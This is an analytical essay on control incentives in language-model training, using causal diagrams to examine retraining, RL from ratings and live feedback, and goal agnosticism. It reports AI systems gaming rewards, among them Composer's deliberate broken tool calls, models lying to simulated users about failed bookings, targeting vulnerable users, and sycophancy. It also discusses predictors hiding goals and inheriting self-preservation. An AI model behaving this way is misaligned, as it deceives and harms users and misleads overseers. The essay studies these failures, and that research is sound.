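The retraining sequence for the café shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer saves the models whose announced forecasts are 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756, and uses each one to make forecasts for a third of the cafés in a city. The table shows each model's score on its own third and on the pooled results, in which 76% of the cafés survive.

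| Announcement | Survival rate among its own cafés | Score on its own cafés | Score on all cafés |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.501 | −0.632 |
| 0.82 | 0.756 | −0.568 | −0.562 |
| 0.756 | 0.705 | −0.614 | −0.551 |

Retraining makes the forecasts more accurate, shrinking the gap between the announced and actual survival rates from 8 percentage points to about 5. Yet each successive model scores worse on its own cafés, because their survival becomes less certain. A developer who kept the model with the best live score would choose the first and least accurate one. This selection would undo the effect of the gradient updates, much as population-based training did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

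Scoring every checkpoint on the pooled results reverses the ranking. An announcement that makes survival more certain now changes the results for all three models, so it no longer gives an advantage to the model that made it. Pooling works for the same reason as context swapping. The cafés must be similar enough to pool, though, and the recommender experiment suggests that real users may not be. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes the stricter rule that no training signal may depend on the effects of a model's outputs.

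The slowest choice is between generations, when a developer decides which models to build on and which to abandon. Selection for effects on later web text is probably weak at this stage, because a developer releases few generations and cannot compare the web that followed one model with the web that would have followed another. Competitors also train on much of the same web, so if one company's model made public text easier to predict, its rivals would benefit too.

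That protection is weaker where the data are private. Suppose a company keeps several versions of a model in use with separate groups of users, trains a successor to each version on that version's conversations, and continues the line whose successor best predicts its own group's conversations. A version that led its users to ask more predictable questions would then have an advantage that no competing version shared. Each training run could still be ordinary next-token prediction on a fixed corpus. An analyst would have to draw the company's choice between versions as the decision, and the successor's score as the utility, to find the control incentive.

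## Training that rewards outputs for their effects

After next-token training, developers usually train a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, a person or program scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scores can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

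Let $A$ be the response and $W$ whatever the response changes before its score arrives. Training maximises the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(C, A, W)]$, and a policy gradient does this by following

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(C, A, W)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(A \mid C)\,\big].$$

As in the café example, the program reinforces responses that scored well by changing $W$ just as it reinforces responses that scored well on their merits. What $W$ contains depends on the kind of training.

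### Four reward diagrams

In each row of the table, the model's policy is the decision and the reward is the utility.

| Training | Path from response to reward | Control incentive possible on | No control incentive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or model ratings | Response → rater's impression → rating | The impression and the rating | The facts in question, and anything that happens after the rating |
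| Automatically checked answers | Reasoning → answer → result of the check | The reasoning, the answer and the result | The stored solution, if the model cannot alter it |
| Multi-step tool use | Action → files and tools → later actions → reward | Everything the actions change on the way to the reward | Changes that do not affect the reward |
| Live user feedback | Response → user's beliefs, mood and actions → feedback | All of these, and whether the feedback enters the training data | Effects that appear after the feedback |

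Suppose a rater reads a response about a tax rule. The response cannot change the rule, but it can change what the rater believes about it, and the rating depends on that belief. A confident tone may therefore raise the score as much as a correct answer does. If another language model does the rating, the score depends on that model's assessment instead. The consequences of following the advice are on the causal path to the rating only if the rater follows the advice before giving the rating.

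For a maths problem, a program can compare the model's answer with a stored solution. Like the label in next-token training, the solution affects the score, but the response doesn't affect the solution. Checks on computer code are harder to isolate. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its model Composer 2.5 on tasks where it had to rebuild a feature that an agent had removed from a working program, with rewards based on the program's tests. Even if a model can't edit such tests, it has an incentive to pass them by any available means. Cursor reports that creating these tasks at scale can cause unexpected reward hacking.

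When a model uses tools, much more of the world lies on the causal path from its actions to its reward. An early action may write a file that a later action reads, and the reward for the finished task is credited to both actions. If developers had trained the gym customer's agent on its success in moving people up waiting lists, the other customer's reservation would have been on that path.

With live feedback, the causal path from a model's output to its score can run through the user's life outside the conversation, because the user may act on the advice and the result may affect the next rating. The path also includes the system that collects the feedback, since a response that never reaches the training data cannot lower the score.

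### Reinforcement pre-training

Reinforcement learning does not always put the outside world on the path. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used it to train a model to predict text that already existed. For each context, the model wrote eight responses, each with some reasoning, $Z$, and a prediction, $\hat{Y}$. A response received a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text that actually came next, and 0 otherwise. The diagram contains

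$$C \to Z \to \hat{Y} \to U, \qquad Y \to U.$$

The reasoning is on a path from the policy to the reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on it. In ordinary next-token training, teacher forcing kept the model's own tokens out of its context. Here, each reasoning token becomes part of the context for the next one, and training rewards the model for steering this text towards a correct prediction. There is still no control incentive on the label, because neither the reasoning nor the prediction can change the corpus.

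Under the new reward, the best policy no longer reports the true probabilities. In the earlier example, the next token was A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A model that always predicts A now earns 0.7 on average, while one that predicts A 70% of the time earns $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A model that could set the next token would earn 1, so the label still has a value of control of 0.3. But the next token is A equally often under both policies, so the model, unlike the café forecaster, has no influence on the outcome for a policy gradient to exploit.

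Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions, using only tokens that were hard for a small separate model to predict. On held-out problems, the trained model predicted 23.75% of the hardest tokens correctly. The starting model got 20.43% right when it predicted directly, but only 1.41% when it reasoned first. Training made the reasoning useful for prediction, as one would expect from the path through $Z$, though part of the improvement may come from practice with an unfamiliar format.

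Halfway through the main run, the training program began to use dynamic sampling, which skips contexts where the model's attempts all succeed or all fail. This adds the arrow from the weights to the selection of passages, because the weights affect which attempts succeed.

*RLP* (2025) describes a later method that also rewards reasoning before prediction, but works on any text and needs no separate program to check the answer. If the text is fixed in advance, the same conclusion about the label applies.

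### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic system mentioned earlier shows how a reward can favour influence that the single-decision criterion misses. The actor's action, $A$, affects the state, $S$, and through it the reward, $R$. The critic supplies a function, $Q$, that estimates the reward for each possible action. The actor's utility is the estimate for the action it chose, $Y = Q(A)$, and the critic's utility is $-(R - Y)^2$.

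Under the criterion, neither the actor nor the critic has a control incentive on the state, because the state does not affect the actor's utility while $Q$ stays fixed, and the critic's estimate does not affect the state. Yet together they act as if they were trying to control the state. According to Kenton and colleagues, Paul Christiano raised this kind of case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

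The recommender from the beginning shows why the pair behaves this way. With the first set of invented numbers, a critic trained on clicks learns to estimate 5 clicks for apolitical posts and 6 for political ones, so the actor shows political posts. Suppose political posts then stop agitating users and get only 4 clicks. If the critic stays fixed, its estimate for political posts remains 6 and the actor keeps showing them. If the critic retrains, its estimate falls to 4 and the actor switches to apolitical posts. The actor therefore responds to a change in how posts affect people only through the critic's retraining.

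The criterion gave the wrong answer because it held the critic fixed. In their post, Everitt and colleagues say that existing incentive concepts need extending to systems with several decisions. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could draw the actor and critic as a single agent, but did not show when this is justified. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond fill this gap in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They count a simple model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if their predictions match under every intervention that can be translated from one to the other. They prove that, in the one-step case, a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the actor and critic. In that model, the path runs from the action through the state to the reward, so the ordinary criterion gives the right answer.

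Conversely, they also prove that under certain conditions, parts whose rules never respond to changes elsewhere cannot form an agent that does. Under those conditions, an actor and critic with fixed rules would therefore not count as an adaptive agent, even if they still chose the actions that training had favoured.

### Learned reward models

A reward model has the critic's role in much language model training. Developers collect ratings of responses, fit the reward model to them, and then train the language model to score well on it. During this last step, no person reads the responses, so the diagram contains only

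$$\theta \to A \to U.$$

Training against a reward model can still reward responses for whatever persuaded raters, even though it appears to remove any incentive to influence them, because the reward model learned from raters whom earlier responses had influenced. If confident mistakes persuaded those raters, the reward model may score confident mistakes highly, and the language model will learn to make them.

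Kenton and colleagues raise a similar objection to rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks. If its designers fit the predictor to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictor and, through it, the recommender's policy. The original diagram doesn't show this dependence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the graphical analysis only if changing the rule for one non-decision node doesn't change the rule for any other.

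How far this applies to a reward model depends on when developers update it. Training against a frozen reward model can teach the language model what persuaded past raters, but it will not respond if later raters become harder to persuade. If developers collect new ratings and refit the reward model in every round, the two models together adapt to the raters much as the actor and critic adapt to the state. The diagram should then treat them as one system with real ratings as its utility, and the path from the system's outputs to that utility again runs through the raters' beliefs.

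A language model can also exploit the errors of a frozen reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on 15 rounds of training to make a chatbot with millions of users more engaging. In version 12, the reward model's win rate, which measures how often it prefers the new version's responses, rose to 70.7%, but users' engagement got worse. The developers then set a rule to keep the win rate below 65%. Training had pushed the chatbot's behaviour towards raising the reward model's score, which was the utility in training, and away from the engagement that the score was supposed to represent. Engagement rose over the whole project, so it and the score usually moved together.

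### The span of the reward

The diagram must also show how long the program waits before it stops counting rewards. If a response at step $t$ receives credit for rewards over the next $h$ steps, its utility is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+h} r_k.$$

An effect that appears only after step $t+h$ cannot change this sum, so this reward gives no control incentive on it. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training actively pushes a model to optimise. He distinguishes it from the "intuitive episode", the unit people would naturally pick out, such as one conversation.

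The two can differ in length, and a selection step can lengthen the incentivized episode, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. A learned reward model can have a similar effect. Suppose it scores each reply by predicting whether the user will still be a customer in a month. The reply gets its score immediately, but replies that seem likely to keep the user as a customer for that month score higher.

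Scoring replies over a short span removes some incentives, but it also leaves later harm out of the score. Suppose a flattering reply gets a rating of 0.9 today and leads to a rating of 0.3 next week, when the user discovers that the plan was bad. A frank reply gets 0.7 today and 0.8 next week. Training favours the flattering reply if only today's rating counts, but the frank one if the two ratings are added, by 1.5 to 1.2. *Position* (2026) argues that current preference training has this problem, because it favours replies that feel supportive in the moment and developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

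Extending the span to include next week's rating lets training penalise delayed harm, but it also rewards slower forms of influence. Anything that affects the user's mood next week is now on the causal path to that rating, including whether the user has come to depend on the chatbot.

### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment on such incentives in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on those that received especially positive or negative feedback.

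The experiments used four settings, which differ in the path from the model's reply to the user's feedback. In one, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure, so within the two-turn conversation the feedback depends on whether the user believes the booking went through. Training taught the model to claim success. In another, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and the model's advice affects the choice. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks. In both settings, the model changed something about the user that lay on the path from its reply to its reward (a belief in the first, a choice in the second), as the diagram would predict.

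Conversations in the other two settings lasted a single turn. Users who wanted to do something harmful, or who held a strong political opinion, gave better feedback to a model that agreed with them. The model learned to agree, even with extreme views. This result follows the path from reply to feedback, but it shows less about changing people, because the users had these wishes and opinions before the model replied.

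The researchers next made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage these users and behave properly with the rest, because this earns more reward. If every user gives 1 for a reply they like and 0 otherwise, good advice for everyone earns 0.98 on average, while harmful encouragement to the 2% and good advice to the rest earns 1. The users' descriptions gave the model enough information to tell the groups apart, so a response incentive on users' traits helped it act on the control incentive.

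Safety training did little to stop this in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training mix. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about success, but it learned to get good feedback by talking users out of booking instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often changed little.

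These results depend on simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with the risky choices is unrealistic. They argue that the harm can still arise if real feedback is flawed for only a small minority of users, because the model can target them. They also tried rewards that spanned up to ten steps, which gave training a longer path to exploit, but found no significant increase in harm over one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training.

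### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seemed to happen with ChatGPT in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had earlier said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

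The decision to release the update also relied on users' approval. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Training and the release decision therefore favoured some of the same user reactions, which made the release decision poorly suited to catching faults in the training.

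The flattery is consistent with a path from reply to user's reaction to rating. But OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its account does not compare the update with an otherwise identical one that lacked the new reward, so it cannot show how much the ratings contributed. The account also does not show that training favoured making users angry or impulsive because this led to better ratings. Users' anger and impulsiveness could have been side effects of a general tendency in the model to agree with them.

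Sycophancy may also come from the original corpus, since people flatter one another in writing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes conflicting evidence. One study found sycophancy in models before any preference training, but a later attempt found none in OpenAI's models at that stage. A sycophantic reply is therefore weak evidence of a control incentive unless researchers can compare the model before and after rewarding it for users' reactions, as Williams and colleagues did.

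### Training on live use at Cursor

Cursor has described two models that it trains on the behaviour of real users. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action and may show its prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. If Cursor trained Tab only on records of what programmers typed unaided, the next action would be a fixed label. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) instead describes training Tab with a policy gradient on whether people accept its suggestions. The action Tab predicts then comes after the suggestion and depends on it.

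In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion when $p$ is above 25%. This reward does not distinguish prediction from persuasion. Suppose 20% of programmers would have written a certain line anyway, and another 10% accept it only because it appears on the screen. The acceptance rate is 30%, and the model earns 0.05 per suggestion for a line that would have earned −0.05 without the persuasion.

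The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. The model got better at earning the reward, but the figures are not evidence that it did so by changing what programmers wanted to write.

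The second model, Composer, writes and edits code as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects responses from users of the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it if it has not become worse. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains fit the intended causal path, in which an edit affects the user's reaction and the reaction affects the reward.

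Composer also learned to exploit two faults in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed a fall in the number of edits.

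A diagram with only the user between response and reward would have missed the first of these behaviours. The actual path was

$$\text{broken call} \to \text{example discarded} \to \text{no penalty}.$$

The second behaviour worked because there was no edit to score. Both behaviours followed paths in the true diagram, but neither depended on winning the user's approval.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. This is plausible for broken calls and missing edits, but less reassuring about influence that users don't notice, such as a gradual change in which designs they consider good. If users came to prefer whatever Composer wrote, both measures would improve, because more of its edits would survive and fewer users would complain.

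Users currently give Composer feedback within about an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work for longer before a user responds and plans to adapt its training to feedback on whole tasks. A single reward would then depend on more of the agent's intermediate actions and more of their effects on the code.

### Separate rewards in therapeutic dialogues

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compares what happens when developers optimise a therapeutic chatbot for different signals from the same kind of conversation. The developers want users to keep coming back, but retention takes a long time to observe, so the study also used signals that appear during a conversation, such as the length of the user's messages. The comparisons below come from simulated dialogues.

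Rewarding only the length of users' messages increased every measure of distress. Users wrote more because they were ruminating, which means going over the same troubles repeatedly, and not because they were more engaged. Distress was not part of the reward, but in these dialogues it appears to lie on a path to it:

$$\text{reply} \to \text{distress} \to \text{longer messages} \to \text{reward}.$$

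This is close to what one would expect from a control incentive on distress. The increase alone does not prove that such an incentive exists, because the replies might have lengthened messages in some other way and caused distress as a side effect. A direct test would be to hold the simulated user's distress constant and check whether the replies still produced longer messages.

Rewarding only signals of therapeutic progress led users to show more insight and write longer messages, but it also increased their negative feelings and hardly changed predicted retention.

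Optimising predicted retention directly also achieved little, raising the prediction by less than half as much as a reward that combined several signals. The retention diagram includes a path through anything that brings people back, but optimisation made little use of it, perhaps because a prediction about a distant outcome gives too little information about which reply to choose now. The combined reward gave better guidance and avoided the failures of the single signals. It also shortened users' messages by about two words, a larger drop than under any other reward that achieved high predicted retention. The researchers interpret this as a further loss of openness.

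## From no control incentive to no goals

Offline next-token training gives a model no control incentive on the text it predicts. Some researchers go further and argue that a model trained this way will probably have no goals about the outside world. The training diagram does not establish this second claim on its own, because it shows only what would raise the training score, and models with very different internals can have the same score.

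### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous researcher porby calls a system without such goals "goal agnostic" and explains the idea in an *FAQ*. The definition has two conditions. First, nobody could correctly describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it has whatever its input. Its utility function, if it has one, concerns only which output follows which input. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. Porby uses "negligible" to mean a probability closer to that of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash than to 0.1%.

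The second condition is necessary because a machine can meet the first and still be dangerous. In an imaginary example, a switch selects one of two programs: InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which tries to cause the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no preference that holds in both positions, so it meets the first condition, but it is catastrophic in one of them. porby argues that a language model also meets the second condition, because its context works like a switch with an enormous number of positions, almost none of which produce DevilBot. However, users do not choose contexts at random, and porby accepts that someone could prompt a strong model into dangerous behaviour. porby thinks people should treat the capabilities of such a model as riskier than nuclear weapons.

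A system meets the first condition only if no description that gives it preferences about the outside world fits its behaviour. A person fits the description "prefers to stay alive", so a person is not goal agnostic, even though a long enough table of inputs and outputs could describe the same behaviour without mentioning the outside world.

The claim applies only to the model, which people often confuse with the process that trains it and the characters it predicts. The model is a function from contexts to predictions, and porby expects it to be goal agnostic. The training process is not goal agnostic, because it pushes something outside itself, the model's weights, towards a lower loss. A character can also have goals. For example, a model that continues the record of a strong chess player's game will produce moves meant to win. Seeing a chatbot pursue a goal therefore does not refute the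 claim, since the goal may belong to the character. But users deal with the character, so the claim is less reassuring for them than it seems.

### Four premises

One can set out the argument from training to goal agnosticism in four steps:

1. In offline training, a prediction cannot change its label.
2. Training therefore does not favour models that steer outcomes over models that do not.
3. A disposition that training does not favour is unlikely to arise.
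4. A model that has no such disposition in training will not show one in deployment.

The claim about labels is true of offline next-token training, but not of later training that rewards a model for users' reactions. porby suspected that the fine-tuning of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had moved them only slightly away from goal agnosticism. The *FAQ* also warns that heavy reinforcement learning with distant, infrequent rewards could teach a model unpredictable ways of getting those rewards. For a model trained that way, the argument covers only the earlier next-token stage.

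The second step follows from the first, and porby adds that training penalises a model for trying to steer. As in the two-token texts, distorting an earlier prediction raises the loss and brings no gain later. But the penalty applies only to steering that the model attempts during training, so a model that would steer only when its outputs could have an effect incurs no penalty.

The third step is doubtful as a general rule, because training often produces features that it does not directly reward. The Othello model that Rofin and colleagues studied represented squares that made no difference to the next legal move. Such features arise as by-products of something that training does reward. Training for accurate prediction might produce steering as a by-product in two ways. A model might learn to search among possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, or copy goals from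 the people whose text it predicts.

The diagram supports the last step least, because deployment adds a kind of situation that is missing from the corpus. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists this as one way a predictor might come to steer outcomes even though nobody trained it on the effects of its predictions. If all its training data is historical, it may generalise badly to a setting where it knows that it can influence the outcome.

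A trait that seems present in training can be absent later. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward in training. Agents trained with coins in many places learned to go for the coin. Offline training has no equivalent remedy for steering, because it would need some examples in which the prediction changed the label, and training on those would no longer be offline.

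Even a predictor with no goal of influencing the world may have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from, as in the bank-run example. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that people cannot always stop a bad forecast from coming true by ignoring it. If a trusted model forecasts a fall in share prices, each shareholder is better off selling, even though all of them would have preferred a rise.

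porby replies that the context nearly always contains information that narrows the choice, and that different contexts will favour different forecasts. To cause consistent harm, a model would need a consistent bias towards harmful ones. As a weak illustration, porby gave ChatGPT a prompt that called for a prediction about something the prediction itself would influence. In eight runs it gave five different words, including "mirror" three times and "consistency" twice. The answers varied but had a common theme, as porby's reply would suggest. They do not show how a model would choose between forecasts with serious consequences.

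### Two predictors with the same training score

The central objection to the argument is that two very different predictors can behave identically throughout offline training. An honest predictor announces the probabilities that it expects to hold once it has announced them:

$$q = P(Y \mid C, \mathrm{do}(Q = q)).$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(Q=q)$ means that the predictor's announcement is $q$, with any effects this has. A steering predictor announces whatever has the highest expected score:

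$$q \in \arg\max_{q'}\ \mathbb{E}[\log q'(Y) \mid C, \mathrm{do}(Q = q')].$$

In offline training, the announcement has no effect on the label, so the honest predictor announces $P(Y \mid C)$. The steering predictor does too, because the log score is strictly proper. The two therefore have the same loss on the corpus. They differ only when predictions affect the label, as in the café example, where the honest predictor would announce 0.5 and the steering one 0.963 or 0.037.

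One can express the objection as a statement about evidence. If we treat training as Bayesian updating, which is a simplification, the odds on the two predictors after training are

$$\frac{P(\text{steering} \mid \text{corpus})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{corpus})} = \frac{P(\text{corpus} \mid \text{steering})}{P(\text{corpus} \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{steering})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

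Both predictors give the corpus the same probability, so the middle fraction equals 1 and training does not change the odds. A larger corpus of the same kind would not change them either.

Checking accuracy in deployment may not expose the difference either. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example in which a decision-maker asks a predictor about two options and takes the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%. If both forecasts are accurate, the decision-maker takes the first option, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.693. If the predictor instead forecasts 20% for the first option and 25% for the second, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.562 because that option's outcome is less uncertain. This halves the chance of success, but the decision-maker sees no bad forecast, because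 the forecast for the second option was correct and nobody tests the one for the first.

Instead of caring about its score, the steering predictor might have some unrelated goal and predict accurately in training because it knows that otherwise the updates would change it. porby agrees that some setting of a network's weights would produce such a predictor. Whether training would find that setting depends on what the network was already disposed to learn before it saw the corpus, which is the last fraction in the formula.

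### Simplicity and rarity

porby gives three reasons why training is unlikely to find a predictor with a hidden goal. A goal that began to form early would spoil some predictions before the model was capable of hiding it, and the updates would weaken it. A model that hid a goal would have to do everything an ordinary predictor does and also keep track of when to hide, which uses capacity that could have improved its predictions. And training moves the weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to jump from an ordinary predictor to a distant alternative that predicts no better.

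The *FAQ* also describes how porby thinks this reasoning would most plausibly fail. Training might produce a powerful internal optimiser that a large share of predictions rely on and that is easy to redirect. If its target changed after it had understood that it was in training, it might keep predicting well as a means to the new target. porby doubts that such an optimiser would arise, that its target could change too fast for training to correct, and that it would still predict as well afterwards.

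The appeal to simplicity depends on how many more bits it takes to specify a steering predictor than an honest one. As a rough calculation, suppose the difference is $k$ bits and each extra bit halves the prior probability. The odds on steering are then $2^{-k}$, or about one in a million for $k = 20$. Specifying a particular goal takes more bits, but if there are $2^m$ possible goals and each takes $m$ bits to specify, the odds summed over all goals are still $2^{-k}$. So $k$ measures the bits needed for the machinery for acting on any goal.

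That added complexity may be small. A model that predicts people well probably already represents plans and the effects of statements on listeners. Also, a predictor that maximises its score needs no separate rule for deployment, since the same rule produces accurate predictions on a fixed corpus and steering elsewhere. But following that rule literally takes extra computation, because the predictor has to estimate the effects of each possible announcement. On a fixed corpus, this work would not change its predictions, so training might favour a network that skipped it. A simple count of bits does not determine what real networks learn, and the *FAQ* does not estimate how much complexity or computation the rule would add.

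Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reply in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that honestly predicting what agents will do differs from being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence outcomes. Their argument concerns harms that a predictor could cause only through very large errors or many coordinated ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor understates the danger on 20 separate occasions. If each error has an independent 10% chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 is $10^{-20}$. Reliable success would therefore suggest that something was aiming at the outcome. They argue that very few predictors with similar losses make such a coordinated set of errors, and that training which never uses the consequences of deployment does not directly favor them. Under several assumptions, they derive from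 this a formal bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor.

The tiny probability in the invented example comes from treating the errors as independent. A steering predictor's errors have a common cause, so the chance of all 20 occurring is roughly the chance that the cause is present. Bengio and colleagues answer that coordinated errors are rare whatever produces them, including an internal optimiser. Training could concentrate on predictors that make such errors only by accident, through a correlation with something it does favour, such as capability or coherence. The disagreement is then about the strength of that correlation, which may not be weak if skill at planning both improves prediction and makes steering easier.

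The argument from rarity is also less useful for ordinary language models than for the system that Bengio and colleagues propose. That system's training would include questions about whether releasing a prediction would cause harm. A steering predictor would have to answer them accurately, which would allow a safety check to block its plan, or answer them falsely and get a higher loss. Next-token training on a fixed corpus need not include such questions, so a steering predictor can have the same loss as an honest one. The argument also may not cover a single self-fulfilling forecast, which might need only one moderately wrong number.

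### Goals copied from authors

A model could also acquire goals without any search for a better score. Suppose a corpus contains thousands of fundraising letters. Working out what would persuade a donor helps to predict the next sentence of a letter, because the writer was trying to persuade donors. As the training diagram showed, the source of the text can have a response incentive, and here the source includes the writer's aim. In deployment, the model writes a new letter with the kind of sentences a fundraiser would choose, and people who read it donate. The letter is aimed at donations even though no training score depended on whether anyone donated.

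Bengio and colleagues regard this as a serious problem. They say that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, in ways that developers neither specify nor control. The lack of a path from prediction to label does not prevent this, because the model learns the goal from the content of the label.

porby concedes part of the objection. A model trained only to predict one particular person would not be goal agnostic, because that person has preferences about the world and a perfect predictor of the person would behave accordingly. But porby argues that breadth removes such preferences. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. In some position the chess player is certain to protect the queen and the antichess player is certain to give it away. If the antichess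 player's preference leaks into the model's chess predictions and it gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.2, its loss there is 0.223 instead of 0. Training then pushes the preference back to the games where it belongs. As the corpus grows to include other games, all kinds of human writing, computer programs and records of physical experiments, fewer preferences remain that fit all of it.

This argument works well against a preference that only some authors have, but less well against one that nearly all of them share, such as self-preservation. porby accepts that a model trained on all humans might keep the values they had in common, and is fairly comfortable with this on the grounds that everyone would endorse those values. But people can endorse self-preservation in one another and still not want it in a system they may need to switch off.

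Because the model also predicts programs and instrument records, such a drive would be conditional. The model would not show it when predicting a temperature log, for example, and so would satisfy the definition of goal agnosticism. But if nearly all its users ask it to write as a person would, the drive could still appear in nearly all its use. Fine-tuning may also remove the condition. porby allows that training a model to be a "helpful assistant" may build in values that suit this character, so that the values no longer depend on a prompt. The distinction between model and character would then give users little protection.

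Bengio and colleagues propose changing the form of the training data so that a predictor treats a statement of someone's goals as evidence about that person. They do not claim that ordinary language models escape the objection.

### Intention and control incentives

Both objections describe a model that aims at something the training score never rewarded. We can describe this as an intention but not as a control incentive, because whether a control incentive exists depends on the utility in the diagram and on what every optimal policy would do. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

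In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

For a policy $\pi$ and a set of variables $Y$, the main condition is that some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

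$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

where $Y_\pi$ means that the variables in $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. No smaller set may satisfy the condition, which keeps side effects out. The full definition also allows the agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

A system can have a control incentive on a variable without intending its effect on that variable. The recommender had a control incentive on the user's opinion even when agitating the user cut the clicks on political posts from 8 to 6, with apolitical posts at 5. Suppose an agitated user would give apolitical posts only 4 clicks. If the user were going to be agitated whichever posts the algorithm showed, political posts would still get more clicks than apolitical ones, 6 compared with 4, so the algorithm did not show political posts in order to agitate the user.

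The reverse case matters more for language models. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that intention has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility. But a diagram used to judge intention normally represents the agent's own beliefs, and its utility is what the agent values. The training diagram has the training score as its utility and no path from prediction to label. A trained model that valued donations, and believed its letters could bring them in, would have a different diagram, with a path from its letters through donations to its utility. The missing path in training therefore shows that the score did not reward steering, but does not show whether the model intends to steer. janus made a similar qualification in the footnotes to *Simulators*.

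### Testing for steering

Nobody can read an agent's beliefs and values directly, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives the behavioural test behind its aspirin and banana examples. The test is to fix an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. The paper proves that the test agrees with the definition of intention if the agent always responds optimally to changes and departs from its usual policy only when another policy is strictly better. Language models meet these conditions only approximately, if at all, and the explosives example showed how a change of wording can produce a misleading result.

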